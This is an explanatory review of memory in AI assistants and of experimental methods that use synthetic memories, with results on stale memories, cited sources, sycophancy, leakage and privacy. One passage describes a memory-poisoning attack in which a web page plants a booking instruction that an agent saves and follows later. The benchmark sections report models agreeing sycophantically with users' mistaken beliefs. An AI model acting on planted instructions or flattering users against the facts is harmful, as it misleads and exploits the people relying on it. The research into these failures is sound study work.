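# Synthetic memory and stale context in experiments on AI agents, and the ethics of using people's data

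## What an AI assistant remembers and how an experiment can change it

An AI assistant's memory is text about a user or past work that the surrounding software stores and gives to the language model in later conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all have memory. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, the assistant can suggest meatless dinners in May without being reminded. Researchers study how memory affects an assistant's behaviour by changing the stored text and comparing the answers. Some write the text themselves about invented people, while others use real users' stored records, which raises questions of consent and privacy.

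The model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. A large language model is a trained program that takes in text and produces text, and ordinary use does not change what it learned in training. Beyond that training, it can draw only on its context, which consists of the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation, the company's instructions, and whatever else the software has put there. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls the usual arrangement episodic, meaning that the system takes a task, works on it, returns an answer and resets.

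The harness is the software that fills the context. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) defines it as the tools, instructions and other infrastructure through which a model can work with files and software. An agent is a model running inside a harness. The model outputs a request to search the web or open a file, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces its next step. The harness also handles memory by saving some text in one session and inserting it into the context of another. A remembered fact therefore reaches the model in the same way as a sentence the user just typed, though the harness may label it differently. Memory is easy to experiment on because changing it means editing text.

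### One fact in four steps

An AI assistant carries a fact from one conversation to another in four steps: writing, storing, retrieving and using it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement of June 2026, includes the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they are travelling to Singapore in July.

The system first has to save the remark. ChatGPT's original 2024 design saved memories only during the conversation and depended on strong cues, such as the word "remember", so it could easily fail to record a trip that the user mentioned in passing. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes memories from the chat history without any request.

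The record may then be stored as its own line or as half a sentence in a longer summary. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing can drop the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still leave a summary that scores well on general recall. A stored line also stays the same as time passes. OpenAI built dreaming partly to deal with this. Once the trip is over, the process should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

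Months of use produce far more text than any one question needs, so the system has to select what to use. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context in a user's history when that is likely to improve the answer, not for every response. The system can miss the record that matters or favour the wrong one. For example, a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches the question more closely.

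Finally, the harness places the selected text in the context, and the model answers from the whole context. OpenAI published pairs of answers to show the difference memory makes. When a user asked for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip, ChatGPT without memory suggested a general tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and other usual stops. With a memory of the user's taste for wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning, it suggested a bird park and a night safari and advised skipping the beach resort. In another pair, the user had returned home to California and wanted take-out that was still open. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT listed all-night places in Singapore, where it was about five on Sunday morning. With the updated memory, it listed restaurants near the user's home. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the feature, so they illustrate the mechanism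 but don't show how often it works.

None of the four steps removes anything. For this reason, Ding and colleagues describe a longer lifecycle that includes validating, updating, forgetting, auditing and rolling back. Their survey finds that research has concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or forgetting it. Systems that store and retrieve information well but do little to correct or remove it are likely to hold outdated memories.

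### Forms of memory

Agent memory has no standard design. Hagar cites a count of at least 35 approaches, but most of what experimenters change takes one of a few forms.

The simplest kind of memory is the saved note, a short, self-contained statement about the user. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Remember that I don't own a car." A summary of past chats condenses many conversations into a few paragraphs, which software rewrites from time to time, so a single fact may have no separate entry that a user or researcher could delete. Some systems also search the old conversations themselves. Claude can do this on request, and the search appears as a step in the chat.

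Agents that work on a computer often read their memory from files. A programming agent may open an instruction file in the project's folder that sets out the project's conventions, and anyone with permission to edit that file can change the information the agent relies on. Agents can also keep records of earlier tasks, such as which steps worked, which tool failed and what the user rejected. Hagar mentions one system, Agent Workflow Memory, that helps agents navigate websites better by giving them reusable procedures. However, an agent may take a procedure from one successful task and repeat it in a situation it no longer fits.

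Papers in this field often borrow names from cognitive science for the same material. Episodic memory holds events, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds skills. Ding and colleagues also list preferences, which are probably the type that users of consumer assistants notice most.

### How consumer assistants create memories, and what users can control

Providers redesign these features every few months, so the details below hold for the second half of 2026.

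ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions from the user. Its newer version continually updates a summary, though users can return to the older list of separate items where that option is available. Claude saves individual topics during a chat, whereas its earlier version, still used on Enterprise plans, compiles a summary every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default for individual Claude accounts. Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and it never saves some items, such as criminal history and immigration status, even on request. Gemini builds a profile from past chats if the user has left on a separate setting that saves those chats, according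 to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*.

All three let at least some users read and correct the result. ChatGPT users can type a correction into the summary, Claude users can edit or delete a topic, and Gemini users can rewrite any line. Google officially limits the Gemini summary to adult subscribers in the United States, although Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

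An assistant may keep its old memories after the user turns memory off. In Gemini, the switch only stops new memories from being created. Claude lets the user either pause memory, which keeps everything but leaves it unused, or reset it, which deletes everything permanently. For a single conversation, ChatGPT has a temporary chat that creates no memories, and the user can choose at the start to keep it from using existing ones. Claude also has a per-chat switch, as Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude agora lembram de você* (2026) describes, and Google is gradually releasing one for Gemini.

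Users are most likely to make mistakes about deletion, because they may reasonably assume that deleting a chat also deletes everything learned from it. In Claude's current version, the related memories remain until the user deletes them individually, and in ChatGPT a saved memory can also outlast its chat. To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat, and any file or connected source containing it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

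OpenAI also acknowledges that the summary users see may omit details and that the sources listed below a response may not include every factor that shaped it. Nobody outside the company can establish which text reached the model, so a researcher cannot determine how a particular memory affected a particular answer.

### Changing only the memory

To measure the effect of a memory, a researcher can run the model in a harness that they control. The researcher fixes the model, the task, the instructions and the tools, runs the task without memory (the no-memory baseline), and then runs it again with one memory added. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance, the memory made the difference. Let p₀ be the share of baseline trials in which the assistant does the thing under study, and p₁ the share once the memory is present. The effect of the memory is p₁ − p₀. In a made-up example,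 an assistant recommends a restaurant in Singapore in 4 of 100 trials without memory and in 61 of 100 with a note that the user is there, so the effect is 57 percentage points. Researchers cannot tell from this comparison whether the content of the note or the mere presence of a note caused the effect, so careful studies add a placebo memory.

Holding everything else fixed is harder than it sounds. Hagar's framework, TRACE, is a software package for this kind of experiment, and its design shows some of what can go wrong. Web search returns different pages from one day to the next, so a researcher can replace the live search tool with one that always returns the same results for a given query. Models vary their answers to identical input, so TRACE repeats every run and treats each as one draw from a distribution. A provider may change a model during data collection, and running the trials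 in random order keeps that change from affecting only one condition. TRACE also blocks files on the researcher's machine that could leak into the context. It logs the complete context before each call to the model so that the researcher can check that it includes the memory.

An experimenter can vary several parts of an assistant's memory. Hagar separates the contents of the records, the rule that selects among them, their wording, and the route by which they reach the model, which might be the system's standing instructions, a hidden message, a tool or a file. Models can respond differently to the same information at different places in the context, so a study that changes a note's content and position together cannot separate their effects.

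The approach has a precedent in audits of search engines and other online platforms. Researchers created sock puppets, which are invented accounts that differ in a single attribute, such as the user's stated age. They ran the same queries from each account and compared the results. Hagar highlights a 2013 audit by Hannak and colleagues, which used identical control accounts to measure how much results varied without personalization. Repeated runs serve the same purpose in a memory experiment. The auditors could not see inside the search engine, but the owner of a harness can read everything that enters the model. However, results from a research harness may not apply to ChatGPT or Gemini, which may select and phrase memories quite differently.

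### Stale, false, irrelevant and planted memories

Memory can do harm in several easily confused ways, and an experiment on one of them is weak evidence about the others. A stale memory was true when the system stored it but has since stopped being true or applicable. For example, "The user is in Singapore" was correct in July and is wrong in September. A false memory was never true. The user may have been asking on behalf of a friend, and the software recorded the friend's trip as the user's own. The two records can be identical word for word, so a model that sees only the sentence can't tell them apart. Attaching a date to the record would help only with the stale memory.

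An irrelevant memory may be accurate and up to date. The user does own a Sony camera, but that has no bearing on a question about take-out. There was nothing wrong with storing the note, but the system should not have retrieved it for that question. A planted memory comes from an attacker, who hides an instruction in a web page. The agent reads the page during an ordinary task and adds a line to its notes about always booking through a certain site. Ding and colleagues stress that such a record can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, when a check of the current conversation would find nothing wrong. Memories can go stale without an attacker or a mistake, simply because time passes, so even a system that records everything correctly will accumulate stale ones. This happens to preferences as well as facts. For example, someone who asked for brief answers during a busy month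 may not want them later.

### Contextual integrity

An assistant can bring up a memory that is true, current and relevant in a setting where it does not belong. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, can explain what is wrong in such a case. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared it, whether or not the information is secret. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transmission, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or by sale. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she is pregnant. The doctor may tell a midwife, in confidence and for the woman's care. If the doctor tells the woman's employer, the sender, subject and type of information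 are the same, but the recipient has changed and the terms of the consultation no longer hold. This violates her privacy even if the employer would have found out within a few months anyway. Assistants with memory routinely create new flows of this kind. For example, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. When ad personalization and memory are both on, the system selects advertisements partly based on what users said in past chats.

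## How researchers build a synthetic memory

Researchers can invent a user to study memory without moving anyone's personal information into a new setting. They write study facts, which are true of no real person, and store them as a synthetic memory in a harness they control. They have to make several choices that can each change the result: which user attribute to vary, how to word the facts, what user and sometimes long chat history to invent, how the memory will reach the model, and what the correct answer is, which they settle before the first run.

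### The attribute and its wording

The attribute is the one thing about the user that differs between conditions, such as a home city, an occupation or a favourite newspaper. It has to be relevant to the task, and it should fit in a short sentence that implies little else. For an experiment on which news sources agents cite, Hagar wrote memories such as "The user identifies as a Republican" and "The user works as a college professor." Hagar used the second to test whether a model infers politics from a job when the memory doesn't state a political identity. Hagar picked that job because an analysis linking American résumés to voter records ranked professors among the most Democratic occupations.

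If a sentence contains two ideas, the researcher can't tell which one affected the agent. Another of Hagar's memories describes a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the 2026 midterm election. If the agent then cites different sources, either the distrust or the theory could be the cause, and the researcher would need two more conditions, with one idea each, to separate their effects.

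The instructions given with a memory also affect the results. Hagar gives the agent no guidance on how to use the memory. *ConMem* (2026), which compares answers with and without a candidate memory, labels the memory as optional and tells the assistant to use it only when relevant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) varies this instruction. When the instruction called for aggressive personalization, users preferred the answer written without memory in 49.3% of comparisons. When the instruction was conservative, the answers with memory had only a small advantage. An experiment that uses a single instruction therefore cannot separate the effect of the memory from the effect of the instruction.

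### The fictional user and the filler

Some experiments need only one sentence about the user. Others need a persona with a history, and researchers usually have a language model write it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled an attribute from a list of everyday topics and had a model generate a persona around it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) started from a public collection of 1,000 synthetic personas with conversation histories and generated 3,298 new messages for 953 of them. They wanted messages that would tempt a model into sycophancy, meaning agreement at the expense of accuracy. To cover the possibilities evenly, they used every combination of five subjects, seven persuasive tactics, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness to disagreement, 210 in all.

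Generated text often doesn't match what the researcher specified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 210 of their messages to two AI judges without telling them which tactic each message was supposed to use. Both judges detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of the messages, but they agreed that it was the dominant one in only 23.3%. A message meant to flatter might work mainly through emotional pressure, so a comparison of tactics would actually compare mixtures of tactics. The problem matters less for the team's main comparison, between users with and without a stored profile, because every condition used the same messages.

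In experiments on long histories, the researcher places the study fact among filler conversations. Chao and colleagues build histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and remove any filler that could plausibly update the fact. Otherwise, a stray remark about a new apartment could change the correct answer unnoticed. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, also add near misses, which are facts that resemble the study fact. If the study fact is the user's address, a near miss might be her sister's new address. A system that only retrieves the latest similar sentence will fail.

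Filler alone can affect a model's answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated mathematics, science and programming, with no personal information, lowered it by 1.45 percentage points. A study that adds a profile and a long history together needs a filler-only condition to separate their effects.

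The distance between the memory and the question also matters. A one-paragraph profile of the matching user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points when it came directly before the question, but by only 3.87 points when the unrelated text came between them. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) found that models generally did better when the relevant fact was in an early or late session than in the middle of the history. An experimenter who always puts the memory next to the question is therefore probably measuring close to the memory's largest effect.

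### How the memory reaches the model

How researchers supply a memory affects whether the model receives it. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that take priority over the user's messages, is always in the context. The hidden message that Hagar placed immediately before each question was always there too. A memory stored in a tool or file may never reach the model, because the agent may not call the tool or open the file. If such a memory has no effect, the researcher has to check the logs to find out whether the model ignored it or never received it.

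*Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) treats delivery as a separate step and writes the whole process as

a = M(q, D(R(q, S))).

Here S is the store of records and q is the question. R selects records, D turns them into the text and images that go into the context, and M is the model that produces the answer a. In one example, R found the right message, the harness included its photograph, and the model correctly placed an object "to the right of the main fillet". When the harness delivered the same message as text only, the model placed the object on top of the fillet. Storage and search worked both times, so a researcher who looked only at the wrong answer might have blamed the wrong step.

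Systems in a comparison can receive memory in different formats even when no one intends to study the effect of format. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) presents memory to some systems as numbered entries. It gives others past conversation followed by a prewritten reply in which the assistant claims to have memorized it. If one kind of system scores better, the format may be part of the reason.

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared stating a user's demographic group in the system prompt with stating it in the user's message. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, and asked for descriptions of all the groups. For each described group, they measured the gap between the most and the least negative description across users. For five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the user's group was in the system prompt.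 The difference between the two positions was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

However, the wording changed along with the position. The user's message gave the identity as a plain "I am" statement, while the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction alone could produce more slanted descriptions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from position. A cleaner design would put the same sentence in both places.

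In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) avoid this kind of confusion by independently varying an outdated note's label, date, source and position. They tested all 16 combinations on four sizes of the open model Qwen3. Without the label that marked the text as notes, every size acted on the outdated value more often, by 23 to 39 percentage points. Moving the note from last place to first raised that rate by 22 points in the smallest model but lowered it by 11 points in the largest, so a layout that looks harmless with one model may distort the results with another.

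### Fixing the answer and checking the items

Researchers settle the correct answer before any model runs, because it is easy to justify almost any response afterwards. Hu and Ramachandran offer three possible actions per scenario and score the choice by matching text, so scoring requires no interpretation. Models may favour an option because of its position in the list, so the researchers run each scenario with the options in every rotation and average the scores.

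Open-ended answers need a judge, usually another language model. *ConMem* hides from its judge which of two answers was written with the memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to record in advance whether each user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. Their AI judge matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 examples, so it disagreed with them on about one in twelve. If such errors are equally common in every condition, they mostly make a real effect look smaller. They are a bigger problem if the memory changes how often the judge errs, for example by making the answers warmer.

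Researchers then check the items. Hu and Ramachandran reviewed all 300 of their scenarios to confirm that each had one unambiguous answer and contained nothing harmful or sensitive. Chao and colleagues had an AI judge screen their scenarios before human experts reviewed and edited every one. Ding and Wu checked their tests by running simple rules on them, such as always choosing the most recent value. If a rule like that scores well, a memory system could pass the test without keeping track of anything.

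### What each control condition rules out

How much a stale memory can lower accuracy depends on the no-memory baseline, which varies by task. Suppose a user asks an agent to book her usual airline, and only the memory names it. Without the memory, the agent can only guess, which gives 33% accuracy with three options. A stale memory can then lower accuracy by at most 33 points, even if the agent follows it every time. In another task, the agent needs the right meeting room, which a calendar in the context also lists. The baseline is then close to 100%, and a stale memory can lower accuracy by up to about 100 points. Hu and Ramachandran wrote 150 scenarios of each kind because a single average would mix results with different baselines.

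Hagar used a placebo note, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", to check whether any note at all would change the answers. The note has no plausible bearing on election news. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a more demanding control, the profile of a different fictional person. It had the same form and as much personal detail as the real profile, but it changed the models' agreement very little. This suggests that the match between the profile and the user mattered more than the presence of a profile.

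Researchers give the model a current memory to check that it can use a memory in the chosen format. If accuracy falls even when the memory is right, the format is causing the drop. The stale memory should differ from the current one only in the outdated value. Researchers can also supply both memories to test whether the model can choose between them. This test is fair only if something in the context, such as a date or an up-to-date record, shows which value is current.

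### An invented example

This example is made up, including the results. Elena Marsh is a translator, and the fact under study is the library branch where she collects her books. She used the Hillside branch until August and switched to Harbour in September. The agent receives her request, "Reserve the new bird atlas for me at my branch," and her library account page, which lists Harbour. It can choose Harbour, Hillside or Market, and the correct choice is Harbour.

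The researcher runs each of five conditions 60 times, in random order. The order of the three branches rotates from run to run, but runs with the same number use the same order in all five conditions. Each run with a memory therefore has a matched run without one.

| Condition | Memory supplied | Harbour (correct) | Hillside | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | None | 57 | 2 | 1 |
| Placebo | Elena plays the cello on Sundays. | 56 | 2 | 2 |
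| Current | Elena collects her library books at Harbour. | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Stale | Elena collects her library books at Hillside. | 39 | 20 | 1 |
| Stale and current | Both library sentences, in alternating order | 48 | 11 | 1 |

The score sᵢ is 1 if run i was correct with the stale memory and 0 if it was wrong, and nᵢ is the same score for the matched run without memory. The matched difference is dᵢ = sᵢ − nᵢ. Suppose the agent was right without the memory and wrong with it in 20 pairs, the reverse happened in 2 pairs, and the two runs scored the same in 38 pairs. The average difference is (2 − 20)/60 = −0.30, a net drop in accuracy of 30 percentage points. Stale-value reliance, the share of runs in which the agent chose Hillside, is 20/60, or 33%. The agent was correct in 17 fewer of the 60 runs with the stale memory than with the placebo, a drop of 28 points, so the memory's content explains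 nearly all the harm.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the memory made no difference, each of the 22 pairs that disagree would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as lopsided as 20 to 2 would occur about once in 8,000 experiments. But the 60 runs measure only how often one model makes this mistake with one library request, not whether it would do the same with airlines or meeting rooms. Hu and Ramachandran therefore treat the scenario as their statistical unit and calculate uncertainty by resampling scenarios.

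### Keeping the test environment clean

Text left over from an earlier run can ruin this kind of experiment. If the agent saves a note about Harbour during one run and can read it in the next, the no-memory condition now includes a memory. Hagar starts every run as a new conversation in its own process and temporary workspace, and the agent cannot alter the memory it receives. Ding and Wu empty the memory store before each test episode, but they let a system carry information between sessions within an episode because they are measuring what it keeps.

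The researcher's own files can also affect the experiment, because many agent programs automatically load the instruction files, installed skills and extensions they find on the machine. An instruction to give short answers, for example, would be present in every condition, including the baseline. Comparing the conditions would not fully remove its influence, because it could make the agent less likely to use any memory. Hagar's software blocks such files and records what each session did load.

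In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) built a fictional workspace so that their experiments would not touch any real user's environment. It is the working directory of "Jordan Kim", an invented software engineer who uses an agent for programming and personal matters. The coding folder holds architectural decisions, preferred tools and a small library of graph algorithms, so the agent has real code to work on. The personal folder holds financial account summaries and investing goals. Two other files describe the assistant's identity and its general rules of behaviour.

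Jordan Kim's files reach the model in two ways. The agent program loads its main instruction files automatically at the start of a session. Those files contain instructions to read the others, which enter the context only if the agent reads them. This copies how people set up such agents, and it lets the researchers put the same kind of text either in a file the model always receives or in one it might not read. A real engineer's workspace would have been more natural, but it would have exposed the engineer's bank accounts to the research team and the companies running the models.

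### Strengths and weaknesses of invented facts

The main scientific advantage of inventing a memory is that the researcher knows the correct answer. If Seattle appears in a real chat log in March and a lease in Portland appears in June, the researcher may have to guess whether the person moved or was helping a friend. There is no such doubt about whether Elena Marsh changed branches, because the researcher invented the change. The researcher can also change a single fact and leave the rest of a life alone, which almost never happens to real people. Researchers can also publish invented material for others to check, as Hagar did with the search results and article texts behind his experiment, but they may need permission first. Hu and Ramachandran fixed their scenarios with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes, but their release was still waiting for internal approval at PayPal,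 where they work.

A synthetic profile is often one coherent paragraph, whereas months of real use leave repetitions, half-finished plans and contradictions. Hagar acknowledges that his one-sentence memories are deliberately minimal and that effects may differ in size when memories accumulate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed assistants behave this way. It is hard to predict whether synthetic memories overstate or understate the effect of real ones. A single relevant sentence next to the question may exaggerate the effect, but many small hints that point the same way could have a stronger effect than any single sentence. Researchers would need to compare synthetic memories with real conversations to measure the error.

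A model may also recognize the material as a test and behave more carefully than usual. Matched comparisons remove this problem only if every condition looks equally artificial. In a study of stale memory, a suspiciously neat note that contradicts an account page may reveal the test, and the model would then seem better at handling outdated information than it is in ordinary use.

When a researcher asks a model to expand a demographic label into a whole person, the model may add stereotypes. It may give the user a job, hobbies and a way of speaking that it associates with the group, and an effect of those details will then look like an effect of the label. To guard against this, the researcher can write the profile by hand and change only the label. If the experiment needs a trait that correlates with the label, the researcher can take it from population data, as Hagar did with occupations.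 Models can also add stereotypes when they answer. Neumann and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rank patients for an organ transplant. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, the model replied in an imitation of Black American speech and changed the order of two patients. When the user's message gave the same identity, the model answered in standard English.

Some personas that appear fictional are based on real people. For example, a researcher who wants realistic users might have a model summarize people's forum posts and replace the names. A neighbour could still recognize someone from the combination of a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job. The persona would also use details that the person shared with a forum in a setting they never agreed to. Starting from a list of attributes, as Chao and colleagues do, carries less of this risk, though the resulting users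 may be less lifelike.

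## Experiments that change what an assistant knows about its user

An accurate, up-to-date memory can still change an assistant's behaviour in ways its user would not expect. In the experiments below, researchers invent the memory but keep it current, so outdated information cannot explain the results.

### Which sources an agent cites

Hagar tested whether a short note about the user changes the sources an agent cites. He asked six models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to help decide the result and which party would win the Senate. Three models were from OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). Each model answered every question ten times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials. One condition had no memory. In eight others, the note gave the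 user's party (Republican or Democrat), occupation (college professor or real estate broker), liking for a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning publisher, or distrust of the mainstream media. In the last, the note was a placebo about a houseplant.

The agent's search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, according to AllSides' ratings of political bias. The tenth put forward a false claim or a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that fabricated mail ballots had changed Senate results in Nevada. Hagar shuffled the articles between repetitions but kept the same order across conditions, so every answer written with a memory had a matching answer written without one.

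The note had the largest effect when it named a publisher the user likes to read. That publisher then appeared among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. The OpenAI models normally cited about three of the ten articles, so the note often brought in a publisher they would have left out. GPT-6 Luna, for example, cited the right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 8% of answers without a memory and 58% with the note. The Claude models normally cited six or seven of the ten, and with the note they mostly moved the preferred publisher closer to the top.

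To measure political lean, Hagar calculated a balance score from the first three articles in each answer,

B = (R − L)/k,

where R and L are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles and k is the number of articles cited, up to three. Without a memory, all six models leaned left, with average scores from −0.10 for Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows how the notes changed the averages across the six models.

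| Memory | Outcome | Change from no memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Republican | Balance score | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
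| Democrat | Balance score | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Balance score | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |
| Houseplant | Balance score | +0.013 | −0.025 to 0.051 |
| Houseplant | Misinformation article cited anywhere | 0.0 points | −3.0 to 3.0 |

In an answer with three citations, swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one raises B by two-thirds. The Republican note's effect therefore equals one such swap in about every five answers. The Democratic note had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, although the leftward shift was clearer when compared with the houseplant note. Hagar suggests the effect was smaller because the answers already leaned left and had less room to move further. That may not be the whole reason, because each question had three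 left-leaning articles and an answer could have cited all of them first.

Neither occupation had a reliable effect. The average balance moved slightly left with the broker note, although brokers are among the most Republican occupations, so there was no sign that the models guessed the user's politics from their job and chose sources accordingly.

The houseplant note made no detectable difference to the averages, which suggests the other notes' effects came from their content. Results for individual models are less certain. Opus 5.5 shifted right by 0.133 with the houseplant note, not much less than its shift of 0.173 with the note about media distrust. Across six models and five outcomes, one or two such differences would be likely by chance.

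The 6.3-point average rise in citing misinformation comes mostly from Opus 5.5. Without that model, the average rise is 1.6 points. Opus 5.5 cited the misinformation article in 54% of its answers with the distrust note and 24% without it. Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20%, but this difference could be due to chance after correction for multiple tests. Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles, with or without the note.

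Models that cite more articles have more chances to cite a bad one. A model that picked seven of the ten at random would include the misinformation article 70% of the time. Compared with that rate, Opus 5.5 avoided the article in both conditions, though much less strongly when it had the note. Hagar's count of citations included references that criticized an article's claim, so a citation was not necessarily an endorsement. Nearly all the additional citations came after the first three in the answer, where a reader may be less likely to follow them.

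### Agreement and irrelevant memories

An assistant that knows a user's opinions may agree with them when it should not. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this failure, which it calls memory-induced sycophancy. If an assistant has a note that the user thinks gold never loses value, and the user asks how gold has performed since 1980, an answer that plays down the long fall in its price after that year would be sycophantic. *PersistBench* also tested for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another part where it is irrelevant. For example, a user might ask for a stretching routine and get advice about coping with her divorce.

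The benchmark has 200 questions for each failure, and every question has an invented profile of 4 to 16 memories. Another 100 questions require the model to use a memory, so a model that ignores its memories does badly on these. An AI judge scored the answers. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy, but only 16.5% for the questions that required a memory. The results for these five models show how much the rates varied.

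| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use relevant memories fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 91.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

Models that used relevant memories well did not always ignore irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both used relevant memories well, but Gemini 3 Pro included irrelevant ones in its answers more than three times as often. This leakage also varied by subject, and was most common when the memories were about the user's education and the question was about health.

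These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose and scored the questions. They ran a search procedure that repeatedly rewrote the memories and questions, favouring versions that made three models fail, and then tested the best candidates on three other models. They also counted a question as failed if any of three answers failed. If a model failed half the time and its attempts were independent, this rule would give it a failure rate of 87.5%. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models on hard cases, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet the problem.

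Memory contributed to both leakage and sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues shuffled the memories among the questions, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous rate. Turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy, but some remained because models also agree too readily without memory.

The team then tried to reduce the failures with different instructions. Telling the models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary made both failures less common, but the models also missed more of the memories they needed. The team reached a better compromise with an automated method that revised the instruction after examining failures. Under the resulting instruction, the model must judge how relevant each memory is and never treat the user's beliefs as facts.

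In a small independent rerun, GPT-5.2 gave sycophantic answers to 57% of the questions, close to the published 59%. The rerun also tested an instruction of this kind with profiles doubled in size by adding one new memory for each original one. The instruction reduced sycophancy from 58% to 41.5% with the original profiles and from 50% to 31.5% with the doubled ones. The reduction was 2 points larger with the doubled profiles, but the uncertainty range ran from 7.5 points smaller to 12 points larger, so it remains unclear whether profile size matters. Doubling a profile also changes its content and the position of the original memories, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the number of memories alone.

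Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much memory adds to sycophancy, and their figures are much smaller. They tested 14 models with 13 versions of the context, which combined a matching profile, another person's profile or no profile with different kinds of long conversation or none. The largest overall increase in inappropriate agreement, the 6.97 percentage points mentioned earlier, came from placing a matching profile directly before the question. This profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

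This is consistent with the failure rates near 100% in *PersistBench*. Both studies used messages that invite agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not keep only the most effective ones. They also subtracted the agreement that occurred without any personal context, which ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models.

Even without a profile, a long personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, including when it came from a different fictional person, whereas technical material slightly lowered it. Personal talk may make models more agreeable whoever it is about. If so, a user who deletes her profile but lets the assistant search old chats would remove only part of the effect. The profile added less, a further 1.82 points, when the model had already received a conversation with the same person, either because the two overlapped or because the conversation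 separated the profile from the question.

The user's attitude made a bigger difference than the profile. Without personal context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The profile's average effect was almost the same for high-stakes messages, where a wrong answer could do more damage, as for medium-stakes ones (6.99 and 6.94 points).

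### Disclosing remembered facts

An assistant can also share remembered facts with people who should not have them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tests for this by giving a model a user profile and a task for which only some of the profile is appropriate. An email to a landlord, for example, might need the user's income but not her diagnosis. The benchmark covers 147 attributes and applies contextual integrity, so it counts both the facts a model wrongly withheld and the facts it wrongly shared. A model that shared nothing would avoid improper disclosures but leave out what the task requires.

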